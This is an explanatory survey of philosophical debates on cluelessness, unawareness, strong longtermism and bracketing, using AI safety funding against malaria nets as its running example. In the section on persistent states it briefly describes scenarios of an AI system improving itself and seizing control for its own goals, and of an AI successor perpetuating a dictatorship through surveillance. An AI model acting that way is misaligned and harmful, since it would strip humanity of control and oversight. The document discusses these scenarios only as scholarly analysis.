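DiGiovanni replies that nobody directly perceives that one action has better total consequences than another. We reach that verdict by weighing the consequences, so our confidence in it can be no more justified than our confidence in the weighing. This is a good answer to someone who appeals only to obviousness, but it is less effective against Chappell, who can say that he is more confident in the verdict than in DiGiovanni's account of what justifies such verdicts.

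### Whether everyday choices would fail too

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raises an objection similar to Dickens's point about sandwiches. He says DiGiovanni's argument would prove too much if it also made people clueless about jobs and medicines.

DiGiovanni argues that the difference in degree matters because people can trust their intuitions to allow for what they have missed when they deeply understand the mechanisms that determine the outcome and have evidence of consistent success in similar situations. Someone treating a headache with a familiar painkiller meets both conditions, but someone trying to improve the next million years meets neither, because superintelligence and space settlement would be new and altruists have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their views.

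The person's goal matters too. A die can land in a vast number of positions, but a gambler cares only which number is on top, so she can ignore the other differences. An impartial altruist cares about the welfare of every being who will ever live, so details she cannot describe matter to her. DiGiovanni puts the threshold at the point where a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in those details.

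This answers the objection that his argument makes ordinary life impossible. A person can take a painkiller to stop her headache even if she has no idea whether doing so will make the whole future better. The threshold is less helpful in intermediate cases. An AI safety researcher trying to prevent a disaster in the next ten years understands some of the mechanisms and has a little feedback, but DiGiovanni's two conditions do not specify how much of each is enough.

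### Ignoring unawareness

Another commenter on the June summary argued that people may as well carry on as before, because if the argument is correct, no other action is better. This works for someone who cares only about the impartial good. But a mother deciding whether to take an AI safety job far from her children has other reasons to weigh, and these may decide the matter if the impartial ones favour neither choice. DiGiovanni adds that "ignoring" unawareness could mean either buying malaria nets or making a best guess about as many far-fetched considerations as possible.

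Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, tries to answer both points. He imagines a gambler with no memories who has seen 99 of the 100 balls in a box, all of them red. If she starts by favouring simple patterns, she should be more than 99% confident that the last ball is red. If she starts by treating every arrangement of colours as equally likely, the 99 balls are no evidence about the last one, and her credence stays at 50%. Crisford thinks she cannot choose between these starting points by pure reason, but that she may act on the first because it is the only one that lets her learn.

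He proposes that altruists choose their starting assumptions in the same spirit. They should assume that the difference in value between two randomly chosen actions is usually small, roughly on the scale of what one individual might experience. Strong evidence can override this assumption, but speculative arguments about enormous effects barely change it.

Suppose the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a trial measures a benefit of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, the altruist's estimate becomes 0.99. If a speculative argument puts the benefit at 1,000,000 with a standard error of 10,000,000, her estimate becomes about 0.00000001. Crisford would treat the measured and speculative effects of malaria nets separately in this way, so the children saved would determine the result. He compares the method to how statisticians prevent overfitting, where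 a model fits random noise in its data.

This gives "ignoring" unawareness a clear meaning, but it seriously weakens the longtermist case, which depends on enormous expected effects. Under Crisford's assumption, such effects are extremely improbable before anyone looks at the evidence. He allows for exceptions such as voting, where people can estimate both the small chance of deciding an election and the size of the effect. Most AI safety projects have no comparable evidence, so his method would help someone donating to malaria nets far more than someone trying to protect the distant future.

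DiGiovanni's reply to practical arguments for precise credences applies here too. Judging that an assumption leads to better decisions requires a standard of "better", which already depends on assumptions about the consequences. The gambler does better by favouring simple patterns only if the box contains one. Crisford concedes that he cannot show his assumption is true, and defends it as a choice people are free to make. That may justify adopting the assumption, but it is not an argument against people who don't.

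### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, instead thinks that much unawareness comes from not having put together things one already knows. Suppose someone knows that people who give up beef partly replace it with meat from smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms for each calorie they provide. When a friend points out that a campaign against beef could therefore increase the total number of such days, she is connecting two things she already knew rather than learning a new fact. West also thinks that people can estimate how much their views would still change if they went on thinking.

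Let v be her current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let R be the total squared change she expects in that estimate if she thinks about it for ever. West assumes that she cannot predict the direction of the change. A standard result in probability theory, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the chance that further thought would reverse her verdict:

P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

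If v is 10 and the square root of R is 2, the chance is at most about 4%. If the square root of R is 30, the upper limit is 90%, which is too high to be reassuring. The conclusion therefore depends on R, which West would estimate from how often and how far her view has already changed. He takes this approach from Stockfish, a leading chess program, which searches longer when its preferred move keeps changing and stops once the choice has settled. He also argues that people tend to think of the most important considerations first, at least in their own judgement, so later ones should matter less and less.

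Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder is hard to reconcile with this last claim, because its later steps reverse the verdict as completely as its earlier ones. Another participant, Pedro Afonso, objected that chess programs can rely on such rules because they have learned from huge numbers of similar games, whereas the future may be unlike anything people have experienced. West answered that the inequality holds in all circumstances, but agreed that estimates of R deserve some scepticism.

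That concession leaves much of DiGiovanni's argument intact. If a person's past changes of mind are a biased guide to her future ones, she may be unable to say whether the square root of R is nearer to 2 or to 30. DiGiovanni also denies that imprecision is merely doubt about a number she would reach with more thought, since he thinks the evidence may not determine any number. West's method deals only with what she could work out from facts she already has, so it sets no limit on the effect of facts she has yet to learn. West accepts that her best guess about the long-run future may still be quite bad.

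## The longtermist case that reducing AI risk survives cluelessness

Greaves, who described complex cluelessness in 2016, does not think it defeats longtermism. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that effects on the far future largely determine which options are best in the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society spends its money or what career a graduate chooses. They reject all five versions of the cluelessness objection that they consider. But they list cluelessness among the three weakest points in their case, along with their cost-effectiveness figures and their reliance on small probabilities of enormous benefits.

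The June 2021 working paper became a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). The chapter repeats the earlier reply on unawareness almost word for word and calls for more research on the same three weak points.

### Persistent states

The washing-out hypothesis, as Greaves and MacAskill call it, is that an action's influence on the world fades so quickly that its near-term effects matter most, even in expectation. They accept that this is true of some decisions. To find exceptions, they look for persistent states, which are conditions that the world, once in them, can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. Suppose the world might soon settle into either of two such states, one much better than the other. If someone can make the better state more likely, the effect will not fade quickly.

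Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival is also persistent on their estimates, since humanity could last for a very long time if it avoids an early catastrophe.

Their other main example is lasting rule by an AI system, which they say could come about in two ways. In the first, an AI system improves itself until it is far more capable than people, then takes control to pursue its own goals. In the second, an authoritarian country is the first to build superintelligence and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and soldiers prevent any rebellion, and the leader eventually hands power to a system that shares his goals. Such a system could copy itself, would not age and could monitor all of society, so its rule might last as long as civilization does.

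Many beings could exist under a good or a bad AI ruler, so improving that future could be worthwhile even if extinction would be no loss. This argument only partly removes one source of doubt about the sign of AI risk work, because a project that changes who controls advanced AI probably also changes the chance of extinction. It also doesn't show that a given project makes the bad outcomes less likely.

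### Lives saved per $100

To support their thesis, Greaves and MacAskill need only one option whose far-future benefits are much greater than the best near-term benefits. They use malaria nets as the near-term benchmark, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence about the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so they start from expert opinion. Experts tended to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI between 1% and 10%, and the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%. Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% for the coming century, which they consider highly conservative. They estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

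These figures imply that $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000, so each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. Multiplying that by the expected number of future beings gives the expected number of lives saved per $100. Their main estimate of the number of future beings is 10^24, but they also try 10^18 and 10^14. The smallest figure is for a future in which people never settle space and digital minds never exist.

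Expected lives saved per $100:

| Spending | 10^24 future beings | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only AI work beats the nets' 0.025 lives on all three population estimates, but it has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has data on how often $1 billion prevents an AI catastrophe. The estimate also depends on how little others were spending. In 2021 only one major foundation made these risks a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. Greaves and MacAskill call this neglect crucial to their argument and are not sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

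### Simple cluelessness and unawareness

Greaves and MacAskill accept Greaves's earlier view on simple cluelessness, that the untraceable effects of trivial acts cancel out in expectation. They add that funding AI safety is different, because the case for it depends on the chance that a grant makes AI safer, as its funders intend, rather than on the chance that it leads to the birth of an unusually good person centuries from now. They think it would be "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity".

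That sentence answers the objection that the good and bad effects mirror each other exactly. It also contains their main assumption about sign, that safety work is more likely to help than to backfire. They treat this as a reasonable judgement and do not argue for it in detail.

They introduce unawareness with an example from the Middle Ages. Someone living then who wanted to improve the distant future would probably not have thought of promoting science, and might instead have supported the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence. People today could be missing something just as important.

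Greaves and MacAskill give three reasons why being unaware of some possibilities does not require a new theory of decision. First, failing to draw a relevant distinction is like lacking a piece of information. Either can change an expected value, but whether a choice is rational depends on what the person has to go on at the time. Second, a decision-maker can include a catch-all for possibilities she has not thought of. Third, even if nobody has thought of the best options, assessments of the known ones are no less trustworthy for that, and the argument requires only a lower limit on how much good people can do.

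The first reason seems right, but it is not very reassuring, since by that standard the medieval donor may have acted rationally too. The second works only if the person can justify a value for the catch-all, which DiGiovanni denies. Greaves and MacAskill say their figures are reasonable even after allowing for unawareness, but they do not explain how they made the allowance. The third reason deals with missed opportunities but is less helpful with missed dangers, because an overlooked danger could mean that a known option does less good than the supposed lower limit, or does harm.

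### Arbitrary credences

A critic could accept that everyone should have precise credences and still object that the evidence hardly constrains what those credences should be. The argument would then show only that strong longtermism is true on Greaves and MacAskill's personal probabilities. They have some sympathy with this objection, but reply that a credence can be unreasonable even if nobody has a watertight argument against it.

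Greaves and MacAskill illustrate how pessimistic someone would have to be with a person who expects only 10^14 future beings, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and thinks $1 billion would reduce that risk by only 0.001% of its size. On these figures, AI safety work saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets do. They consider this combination of views unreasonable, but accept that the issue is contentious.

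The work saves fewer than 0.025 lives per $100 only if several estimates are pessimistic at once. With 10^14 future beings and the original figures for everything else, it saves 100 lives per $100. Lowering only the risk of catastrophe, to 0.001%, reduces this to one life, and lowering only the effect of the spending reduces it to 0.1. If both figures are low but the expected population is 10^18, the work saves ten lives. The argument is therefore fairly robust to doubts about the size of the benefit, as long as there is a benefit.

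### How wide a reasonable representor can be

Greaves and MacAskill consider what would follow if rational people had imprecise credences, but do not say whether rational people may or must have them. In their version, a representor contains pairs of probability and value functions, so it can reflect doubt about what is good as well as about what will happen.

The objection is that any reasonable representor may include at least one pair on which AI risk work does no more good than the nets in the near term. If the same is true of every other option for helping the far future, strong longtermism is at least not determinately true. Greaves and MacAskill reply that they don't think any reasonable representor contains a probability function on which AI risk work saves only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. They admit this is less clear than the claim that nobody should adopt such a function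 as their only one.

Their reply is about how wide the representor is, and it is compatible with imprecise credences. Suppose the functions in a donor's representor put the benefit of AI risk work anywhere from one life to one trillion lives per $100. Her credences are extremely imprecise, but every function puts the benefit above 0.025 lives, so the maximality rule would require her to prefer the work to a sure near-term benefit of that size. She could accept most of what Mogensen says about imprecision and still deny that a reasonable representor is wide enough to make AI risk work optional.

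The rejoinder is that even an expected benefit of 0.001 lives is still a benefit, and the representor may also include functions on which the work does net harm. Someone who thinks the work might do harm on balance need not believe that the future will be small, that AI is safe or that money has little effect. She may agree with Greaves and MacAskill about the stakes and disagree only about the sign of the money's effect.

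For example, suppose that $1 billion will either lower or raise the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. If a donor's credence that it will lower the probability is 55%, the expected reduction is 0.001 percentage points. This is Greaves and MacAskill's figure, so on their main population estimate the spending saves an expected one trillion lives per $100. If her credence is 45%, the expected loss is one trillion lives per $100. If her representor includes both credences, she cannot say whether the spending is better than nothing.

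A larger future does not help her, because it increases the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. With 10^14 future beings, the range is from 100 lives lost to 100 lives saved, and with 10^24 it is from one trillion lost to one trillion saved. Reaching an estimate of 0.001 lives required several very pessimistic assumptions, but here the estimate becomes negative if her credence that the work does good is even slightly below 50%.

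Greaves and MacAskill describe two AI scenarios that suggest one reason to take such credences seriously. They define AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Success would make a system less likely to take over in pursuit of its own goals. But an authoritarian leader who wants an AI successor to preserve his ideology also needs a system that reliably does what he intends, so the same research might make permanent dictatorship more likely.

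None of this shows that harm is as likely as benefit. Greaves and MacAskill may be right that success is more likely, and a donor who acts on her best guess could reasonably follow them. But their remark about pessimism is directed at someone who insists that success is no more likely than backfiring, whereas a donor with imprecise credences only declines to rule that out. To exclude the credence functions on which safety work is harmful in expectation, Greaves and MacAskill would need evidence about how often it backfires and how badly. Someone could examine this by putting a range on each parameter and calculating whether the total can be negative.

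Probability functions on which AI safety spending raises the risk of catastrophe threaten the case for that spending more than they threaten strong longtermism itself. Such a function may also imply that stopping the spending would lower the risk, and the far-future benefits of stopping it could be much greater than those of bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill mention that one could test strong longtermism on each function separately and call it determinately true if it holds on all of them. It could pass that test even if the best option differed between functions. A funder would then know that the far future matters most without knowing which project to support. However, they also propose research and long-term saving for people who doubt every direct project.

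Their comparison also leaves out the long-run effects of the nets, which are central to Mogensen's argument. A donor has to compare the total effects of both options. On a function where AI safety work is beneficial, nets could do more good only if they improved the far future about as much per dollar as work designed for that purpose. Greaves and MacAskill think this unlikely and, citing Gregory Lewis, call it a "surprising and suspicious convergence". Their reply is reasonable, so the more serious problem is that AI safety work might do more harm than good.

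### Ambiguity aversion

Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. Economists call this preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion. It seems to favour malaria nets, whose near-term effects researchers have measured, over AI safety.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that an altruist who dislikes ambiguity should dislike it in the state of the world, not in the difference she makes. Suppose someone will already receive $100 if a red ball is drawn from the unknown urn. If she can add a $100 bet on black, ambiguity aversion favours placing it on the same urn, even though that bet is ambiguous on its own, because the ambiguity in the two bets then cancels out.

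The risk of human extinction is already very ambiguous, with published estimates ranging from about 1% to 50%. Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that funding pandemic preparedness would make the overall prospect more ambiguous. They also consider ambiguity aversion irrational, though they acknowledge some philosophers defend it.

Whether the reply works depends on how the added bet relates to the existing risk. A second bet on red in the unknown urn would increase the ambiguity, and so could a safety project that might itself cause a catastrophe. The example of pandemic preparedness therefore does not show that the reply works for AI. Even if the reply does work, it leaves open whether AI safety work does more good than harm.

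### Tarsney's model

Greaves and MacAskill do not model how quickly an effect on a persistent state might disappear. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on reducing existential risk, for instance through research on dangerous pathogens. He estimates that the health programme produces 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of healthy life. The existential risk project slightly raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years.

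Even if the project succeeds, later events could cancel its effect. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilization it saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place, so that extinction would have mattered less in the long run. In the simpler of Tarsney's two models, where humanity never settles other star systems, the expected value of the project is

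EV = p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the probability of survival, v is the value of civilization per year, and r is the expected number of cancelling events per year. The term e^(−rt) is the probability that no cancelling event has happened in the t years after the first thousand, and T is when civilization must end even without one.

Tarsney chooses a deliberately low value for p. He assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to the task. One million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^−14. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI work imply a change in risk about 500,000 times as large for the same money.

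If civilization produces 6 billion quality-adjusted life years annually, the project is worth 0.00012 of them for each year its effect lasts. To match the health programme, the effect would have to last more than 80 million years on average, so r would have to be below about 0.000000012, which Tarsney considers very demanding. If p were as large as Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply, r would only have to be below about 0.006, or one cancelling event every 170 years.

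In Tarsney's other model, humanity spreads to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars it can use grows roughly with the cube of time, so a lasting effect becomes far more valuable. Even with his low value for p, the project does better than the health programme if r is below about 0.000135, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years. He thinks this is plausible but not obvious.

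Uncertainty about the models strengthens the case for the project, because the most favourable possibilities add so much expected value. Suppose someone gives space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, gives r the same chance of being one in a million or less. The project is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. Tarsney concludes that longtermism looks robust for people who maximize expected value, but that it may depend on "Pascalian" probabilities, meaning minuscule chances of astronomical benefits.

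Tarsney's model does not answer the rejoinder about net harm. He assumes precise probabilities and sets aside harmful side effects, because he thinks longtermists and their critics mainly disagree about whether anyone can predictably improve the far future. He notes that p can be negative, but adds that someone would consider the project as a way to protect humanity only if she thought p was positive. He also assumes that survival is better than extinction in expectation.

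Changing the sign of p reverses the result without changing its size. In the case with two one-in-a-thousand probabilities, the project would then do at least 47 times as much harm as the health programme does good. A low value of r makes the project's effects last longer whether it succeeds or backfires.

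## The view that incalculable effects may be set aside

Greaves and MacAskill respond to cluelessness by arguing that work on AI risk probably does more good than harm. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) grant that nobody can tell whether it does, but propose that an altruist should set aside ("bracket out") the effects about which she is clueless and decide based on the rest. DiGiovanni, one of the paper's four authors, had expressed doubts about the idea earlier that year.

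Many people already reason roughly like this when they give to malaria charities without considering effects in the year 3000. Bostrom also advised favouring near-term aims, but as a hedge while one's reasoning is unstable. Bracketing is a separate theory of what to choose, not a rule of thumb for maximizing expected value. It also differs from giving effects less weight the later they come, which Kollin and colleagues think is indefensible. Bracketing sets aside effects that are too hard to judge, and an early effect can be harder to judge than a later one.

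### The definition

The theory starts from a list of beneficiaries. For a group G of them, the value of option a on a probability function P is

V(a) = Σ P(w | a) Σ uᵢ(w)

where the first sum runs over the ways w that the world could be, the second runs over the beneficiaries i in G, and uᵢ(w) is how well w goes for i. Option a is better than b for G if its value is at least as high on every function in the altruist's representor and higher on at least one. If a does better on one function and b does better on another, she is clueless about G. Three definitions follow:

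- A bracket-set is a non-empty group about which she is not clueless, for a given pair of options.
- A bracket-set is maximal if no larger bracket-set contains it.
- Option a ranks above b if it is at least as good for every maximal bracket-set and better for at least one.

If the maximal bracket-sets disagree, the theory ranks neither option above the other, and she may choose either.

Suppose a donor can either buy malaria nets or grant a sick child's wish, and future generations get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 0.3 if she grants the wish, but could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 if she buys nets, because the nets may increase the population.

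| | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to +20 | −60 to +30 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | +5 | +6 |

The totals are incomparable, but for the two children alone, the nets are better by 10 to 1. If the donor also counts future generations, whether with one child or both, she becomes clueless again. The two children are therefore the only maximal bracket-set, so she should buy the nets.

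These are Kollin and colleagues' figures, with one correction to the range for the nets, which starts at 0.3 in their version. On their range the nets never lower the chance that resources run out, so they are never better for future generations and are nearly always worse. Future generations and the sick child would then form a maximal bracket-set that favours the wish, the two children would form another that favours the nets, and the donor would get no verdict. The slip is easy to correct, but it shows that the theory sets an effect aside only if its direction is unclear, and keeps an effect of unknown size if its direction is known.

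### Why this is not cancellation

In Greaves's simple cases, remote effects cancel out, so the act with the better visible effects has the higher expected value. Here the nets change the prospects of future generations by anything from −75 to +15. Kollin and colleagues conclude that the donor should choose the nets, but not that the nets have better total consequences. They treat their conclusion as a claim about choiceworthiness.

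The two views also differ in how new evidence changes what the donor should do. Suppose she learns that the nets will harm future generations by a further 12 units. If all the other long-run effects had cancelled out, the nets' advantage of 9 would become a deficit of 3, and she should grant the wish. Under bracketing, the effect on future generations now ranges from −87 to +3. Since it could still be good or bad, she should still buy the nets. Bracketing therefore keeps her from changing her mind with every new speculation, but it can also make her ignore a harm she has good reason to expect, because that harm is grouped with effects she can't judge.

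The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to principles of this kind. He argues that when two options are incomparable for someone, the reasons on each side are not exactly balanced, so a further reason need not decide the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes the orthodox way of weighing reasons, which is what is in dispute. That is fair, but it leaves their own view resting mainly on the appeal of its verdicts in cases like the nets.

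Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. In an example from Kollin and colleagues, a beats b and b beats c, each time because one beneficiary gains a unit while the other's prospects are unclear. But c beats a, because the second beneficiary now clearly gains 8 to 10 units, which outweighs the first one's loss of 2. Someone who follows this ranking step by step could agree to swap a for a slightly worse version of a. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having the agent first discard every plan that imprecise expected value rules out, then bracket only among the plans that remain. They are less sure how the theory should handle a chance to gather information that would change which beneficiaries the agent can judge.

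### Protecting people now alive from AI

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours near-term causes. They accept that we may know the value of some lasting outcomes, such as extinction or a benevolent superintelligence, but deny that we know how our actions affect their probability. They draw on Simon Friederich, who points out that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and that publicizing catastrophic risks could give ideas to people who want to cause harm.

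In the discussion of Clifton's overview of the theory, *Bracketing cluelessness* (2025), a commenter objected that an AI catastrophe might come soon and kill the people who sleep under the nets. The reply was that somebody would still have to show that a particular project lowers the risk and helps more per dollar than the best alternatives, such as work on animal welfare.

Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that spending $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 per life, compared with about $4,000 for bed nets. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% instead of their 0.1%, the cost falls to $1,250 per life. AI safety work can therefore be competitive without counting the far future, provided that the work helps.

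Bracketing removes some of the doubts about AI safety work, because the altruist no longer has to know whether humanity's survival will be good over millions of years. But if safety work also speeds up AI, the resulting catastrophe would kill people now alive as well. The donor described earlier thinks $1 billion will either raise or lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and her credence that it will lower the risk ranges from 45% to 55%. The effect on people now alive then ranges from 80,000 expected deaths to 80,000 expected lives saved. She is clueless about this effect too, so she sets it aside and decides on the basis of the children whom bed nets would protect.

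If her credence ranged from 51% to 60%, the work would save between 16,000 and 160,000 lives. Effects on people now alive would then count, and AI safety work would be better than doing nothing as long as no other maximal bracket-set counted against it. But $1 billion of nets would save more, about 250,000 lives. If the change in risk were ten times as large, the work would save between 160,000 and 1.6 million lives, and it would again be unclear whether it was better than the nets. Protecting people now alive can therefore still count in a project's favor under bracketing, but only if the project's near-term sign is clear.

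### What counts as a beneficiary

So far "future generations" has counted as a single beneficiary, but dividing them into groups can change the verdict. DiGiovanni had made a similar point before the paper appeared. A donor could say that she is confident about the children and clueless about everything else. She could also say that she is confident her donation makes some vast, happy future less likely, and that she is clueless about everything else.

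If the beneficiaries are individual people, the theory tends to give no recommendation. Clifton explains that almost any act changes who will be born, so an altruist can build one maximal bracket-set around the happy people who will exist only if she does a, and another around those who will exist only if she does b, and the two sets favour different acts. With AI safety work, she could start from the people now alive and reach a set that favours a project, or start from people who would exist only under a permanent dictatorship that the project made possible and reach a set that opposes it. The same problem arises for the malaria nets.

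Using regions of space and time instead gives more guidance. A region of Earth in the year 3000 might contain one happy person if she takes action a and a different one if she takes action b. She can't tell which is more likely, so she sets the whole region aside. But it is hard to see why regions should matter morally. Clifton thinks we may have to choose between units that matter and units that give the intuitive answers, and is open to regions being the best available.

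Bracketing by region doesn't guarantee an answer even in the near term. In Clifton's example, a campaign against eating meat spares farmed animals but may lead to more wild animals with bad lives, and the maximal bracket-sets built around each group give opposite verdicts. AI risk could produce a similar conflict, since a catastrophe that killed all humans would also end factory farming. An altruist who cannot weigh the human losses against the animals' suffering might get no verdict on whether to prevent the catastrophe.

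### The person-centred version

*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a competition entry published on the EA Forum in August 2026 under the name Impartial Partially, defends individual people as the right unit. It revives a simpler "bottom-up" rule that Kollin and colleagues had considered and rejected in favor of a "top-down" one. Under the top-down rule, the altruist looks for the largest groups about which she has a verdict. Under the bottom-up rule, she considers each person separately, sets aside everyone for whom she can't tell which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest.

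Kollin and colleagues rejected this because of a case with three people and an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Option A gives Ann 1 unit for certain, and gives 10 to either Bob or Cara, depending on the event. Option B gives Ann nothing, and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Cara would have got nothing under A. Whatever happens, the total is 11 under A and 20 under B. But it is unclear which option is better for Bob, and likewise for Cara, so the bottom-up rule sets them both aside and favours A because Ann does better under it, while the top-down rule favours B.

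*Impartial Partially* accepts this result. Ann could object to B because of her own welfare, whereas neither Bob nor Cara has a complaint about either option. Combining Bob's and Cara's welfare creates a reason for B that neither of them provides individually. The result will appeal to people who think that altruism is about helping individuals. It is a serious problem for someone who wants the greatest total welfare, because she knows before choosing that A will produce 9 fewer units of welfare than B.

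Clifton found the case for the rule compelling but asked how it treats people whose existence depends on the choice. If not existing counts as zero, every happy person in a possible utopia counts in favour of whichever act makes her existence more likely. All these people stay in the calculation, and nobody can say which side outweighs the other. Impartial Partially replied that a theory is sometimes right to give no verdict. Someone whose life would be miserable gives a reason against creating her, and if the altruist can't weigh that against another person's gain, either choice is permissible. DiGiovanni agreed that giving no verdict need not count against a moral theory, but noted that the entry had promised guidance.

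Another commenter described an option that gives you a tasty snack, leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in a hundred years, and has large, unclear effects on the far future. Those effects swamp the injured person's prospects, so the rule leaves her out and tells you to have the snack. This is the same problem as the hidden loss of 12 units. Impartial Partially answered that other moral reasons forbid leaving the glass, and conceded that the right units might be moments in a person's life, in which case the injury would count by itself. DiGiovanni also prefers moments to whole lives, but thinks they bring back the conflict between beneficiaries who exist under only one option.

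Applied to AI safety, the person-centred rule counts people now alive only if the work clearly improves their individual prospects. If it is unclear for each of them whether the work helps or harms, the rule sets aside all eight billion. If the work clearly helps them, they still have to be weighed against everyone whose existence depends on whether a catastrophe happens, which is where Clifton's question arises.

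### Setting aside whole moral views

DiGiovanni doubts that any well-motivated choice of beneficiaries fixes the original theory, so in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (October 2025) he brackets normative views rather than beneficiaries. He defines a normative view as a combination of a moral theory, principles for forming beliefs and a rule for making decisions. One such view combines impartial consequentialism with imprecise credences and the maximality rule. That view does not even imply that kicking a puppy is wrong, since the cruelty might move a bystander to work harder at her AI safety job, with unclear effects on extinction risk.

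Most people also give weight to other views, but the usual way of combining views, taking a weighted average, fails here. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.9 to the clueless view, which scores kicking the puppy anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000 compared with not kicking it, and 0.1 to her conscience, which scores it at −50. The weighted average runs from −905 to +895, so she still can't tell whether kicking the puppy is better or worse overall. DiGiovanni says she should look for the largest sets of views that still give a verdict when combined. Here the only such set contains just her conscience, so she should not kick the puppy.

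He thinks it plausible that this method favours near-term causes. Once the clueless view is excluded, she can still use the original form of bracketing, even if its problems lead her to give it little weight, and he thinks it favours helping people and animals soon. But she can also use views that rely on precise best guesses, and these often favour AI safety work by enormous margins. If one trillion expected lives count on the same scale as a thousand, even a small weight on longtermism is enough to determine her choice.

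DiGiovanni denies that the scales are the same. There are much better reasons for a 50% credence that a fair coin will land heads than for a 50% credence that AI will disempower humanity, and he thinks the reasons behind longtermist estimates are too shaky to support astronomical stakes. A longtermist can object that he counts one doubt twice, since distrust of best guesses is already a reason to give low weight to views that rely on them. DiGiovanni admits that favouring longtermism under his method is not obviously unreasonable.

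DiGiovanni's advice on AI also depends on what else a person could do. Someone choosing a career may take near-term work, because a career in AI safety would use up years they could have spent helping others. But if a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needs strategic advice, giving it sacrifices little by near-term standards. DiGiovanni thinks the person should give the friend the advice that their own longtermist views recommend.

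Moral views, like beneficiaries, can be grouped in more than one way. DiGiovanni reports a case, proposed by Kuutti Lappalainen, in which an engineer named Elena can leak a dangerous design flaw to the press or report it internally. If she divides her moral outlook into two views, a slightly partial consequentialism and virtue ethics, both options are permissible. If she splits each of those views in two, only one option is permissible. DiGiovanni leaves the general problem to later work, but argues that obviously immoral acts are ruled out however the views are divided.

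Another entry in the August competition, *Metanormative Bracketing Needs a Rule for How We Slice Up Views*, proposes counting only verdicts that hold on every legitimate grouping of views. The ban on kicking puppies passes this test, but according to the entry, the argument for near-term causes fails because it treats longtermism as one weakly supported block. At least one longtermist view could support long-term projects without precise best guesses, using a decision rule that Clifton has suggested for imprecise probabilities. Clifton, however, thinks that our beliefs about the far future are too vague for the rule to apply. The entry concedes that its test would leave more choices undecided and that it doesn't specify exactly which groupings are legitimate.

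Buhler questioned why only moral views may be set aside. For example, someone might be unsure whether long-run effects dominate or fade within a century, which is a question of fact. If she may set aside a moral view that leaves her clueless, it seems arbitrary that she may not set aside a factual hypothesis that does the same. DiGiovanni replied that some suspicion of the special status he gives to normative views is fair, but he still thinks that status is justified because moral deliberation compares the verdicts of whole views. If factual hypotheses could be set aside too, a supporter of AI safety work could set aside those on which the work's sign is unclear and keep those on which it helps.

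## Whether credences should be imprecise and which decision rule follows

Bracketing, the maximality rule and DiGiovanni's case for suspending judgement all assume that a rational person may have imprecise credences. If her credences must be precise, every option has a single expected value for her, and a project to reduce AI risk is either better than the alternative, worse or exactly as good. Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfect rationality requires precise credences.

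The philosopher Adam Elga grants that imprecise credences are tempting when there is little evidence. In his example, a stranger has pulled toothpaste and a live jellyfish from a bag, and you have to judge what will come out next. But he objects that nobody can explain how a person with imprecise credences should act.

### Elga's two bets

Suppose a woman's credence that it will rain tomorrow runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Elga offers her two bets, one straight after the other. He describes both in advance, she learns nothing about the weather in between, and she cares only about money.

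- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever the weather. Declining both leaves her with nothing, so Elga thinks a rational person would take at least one.

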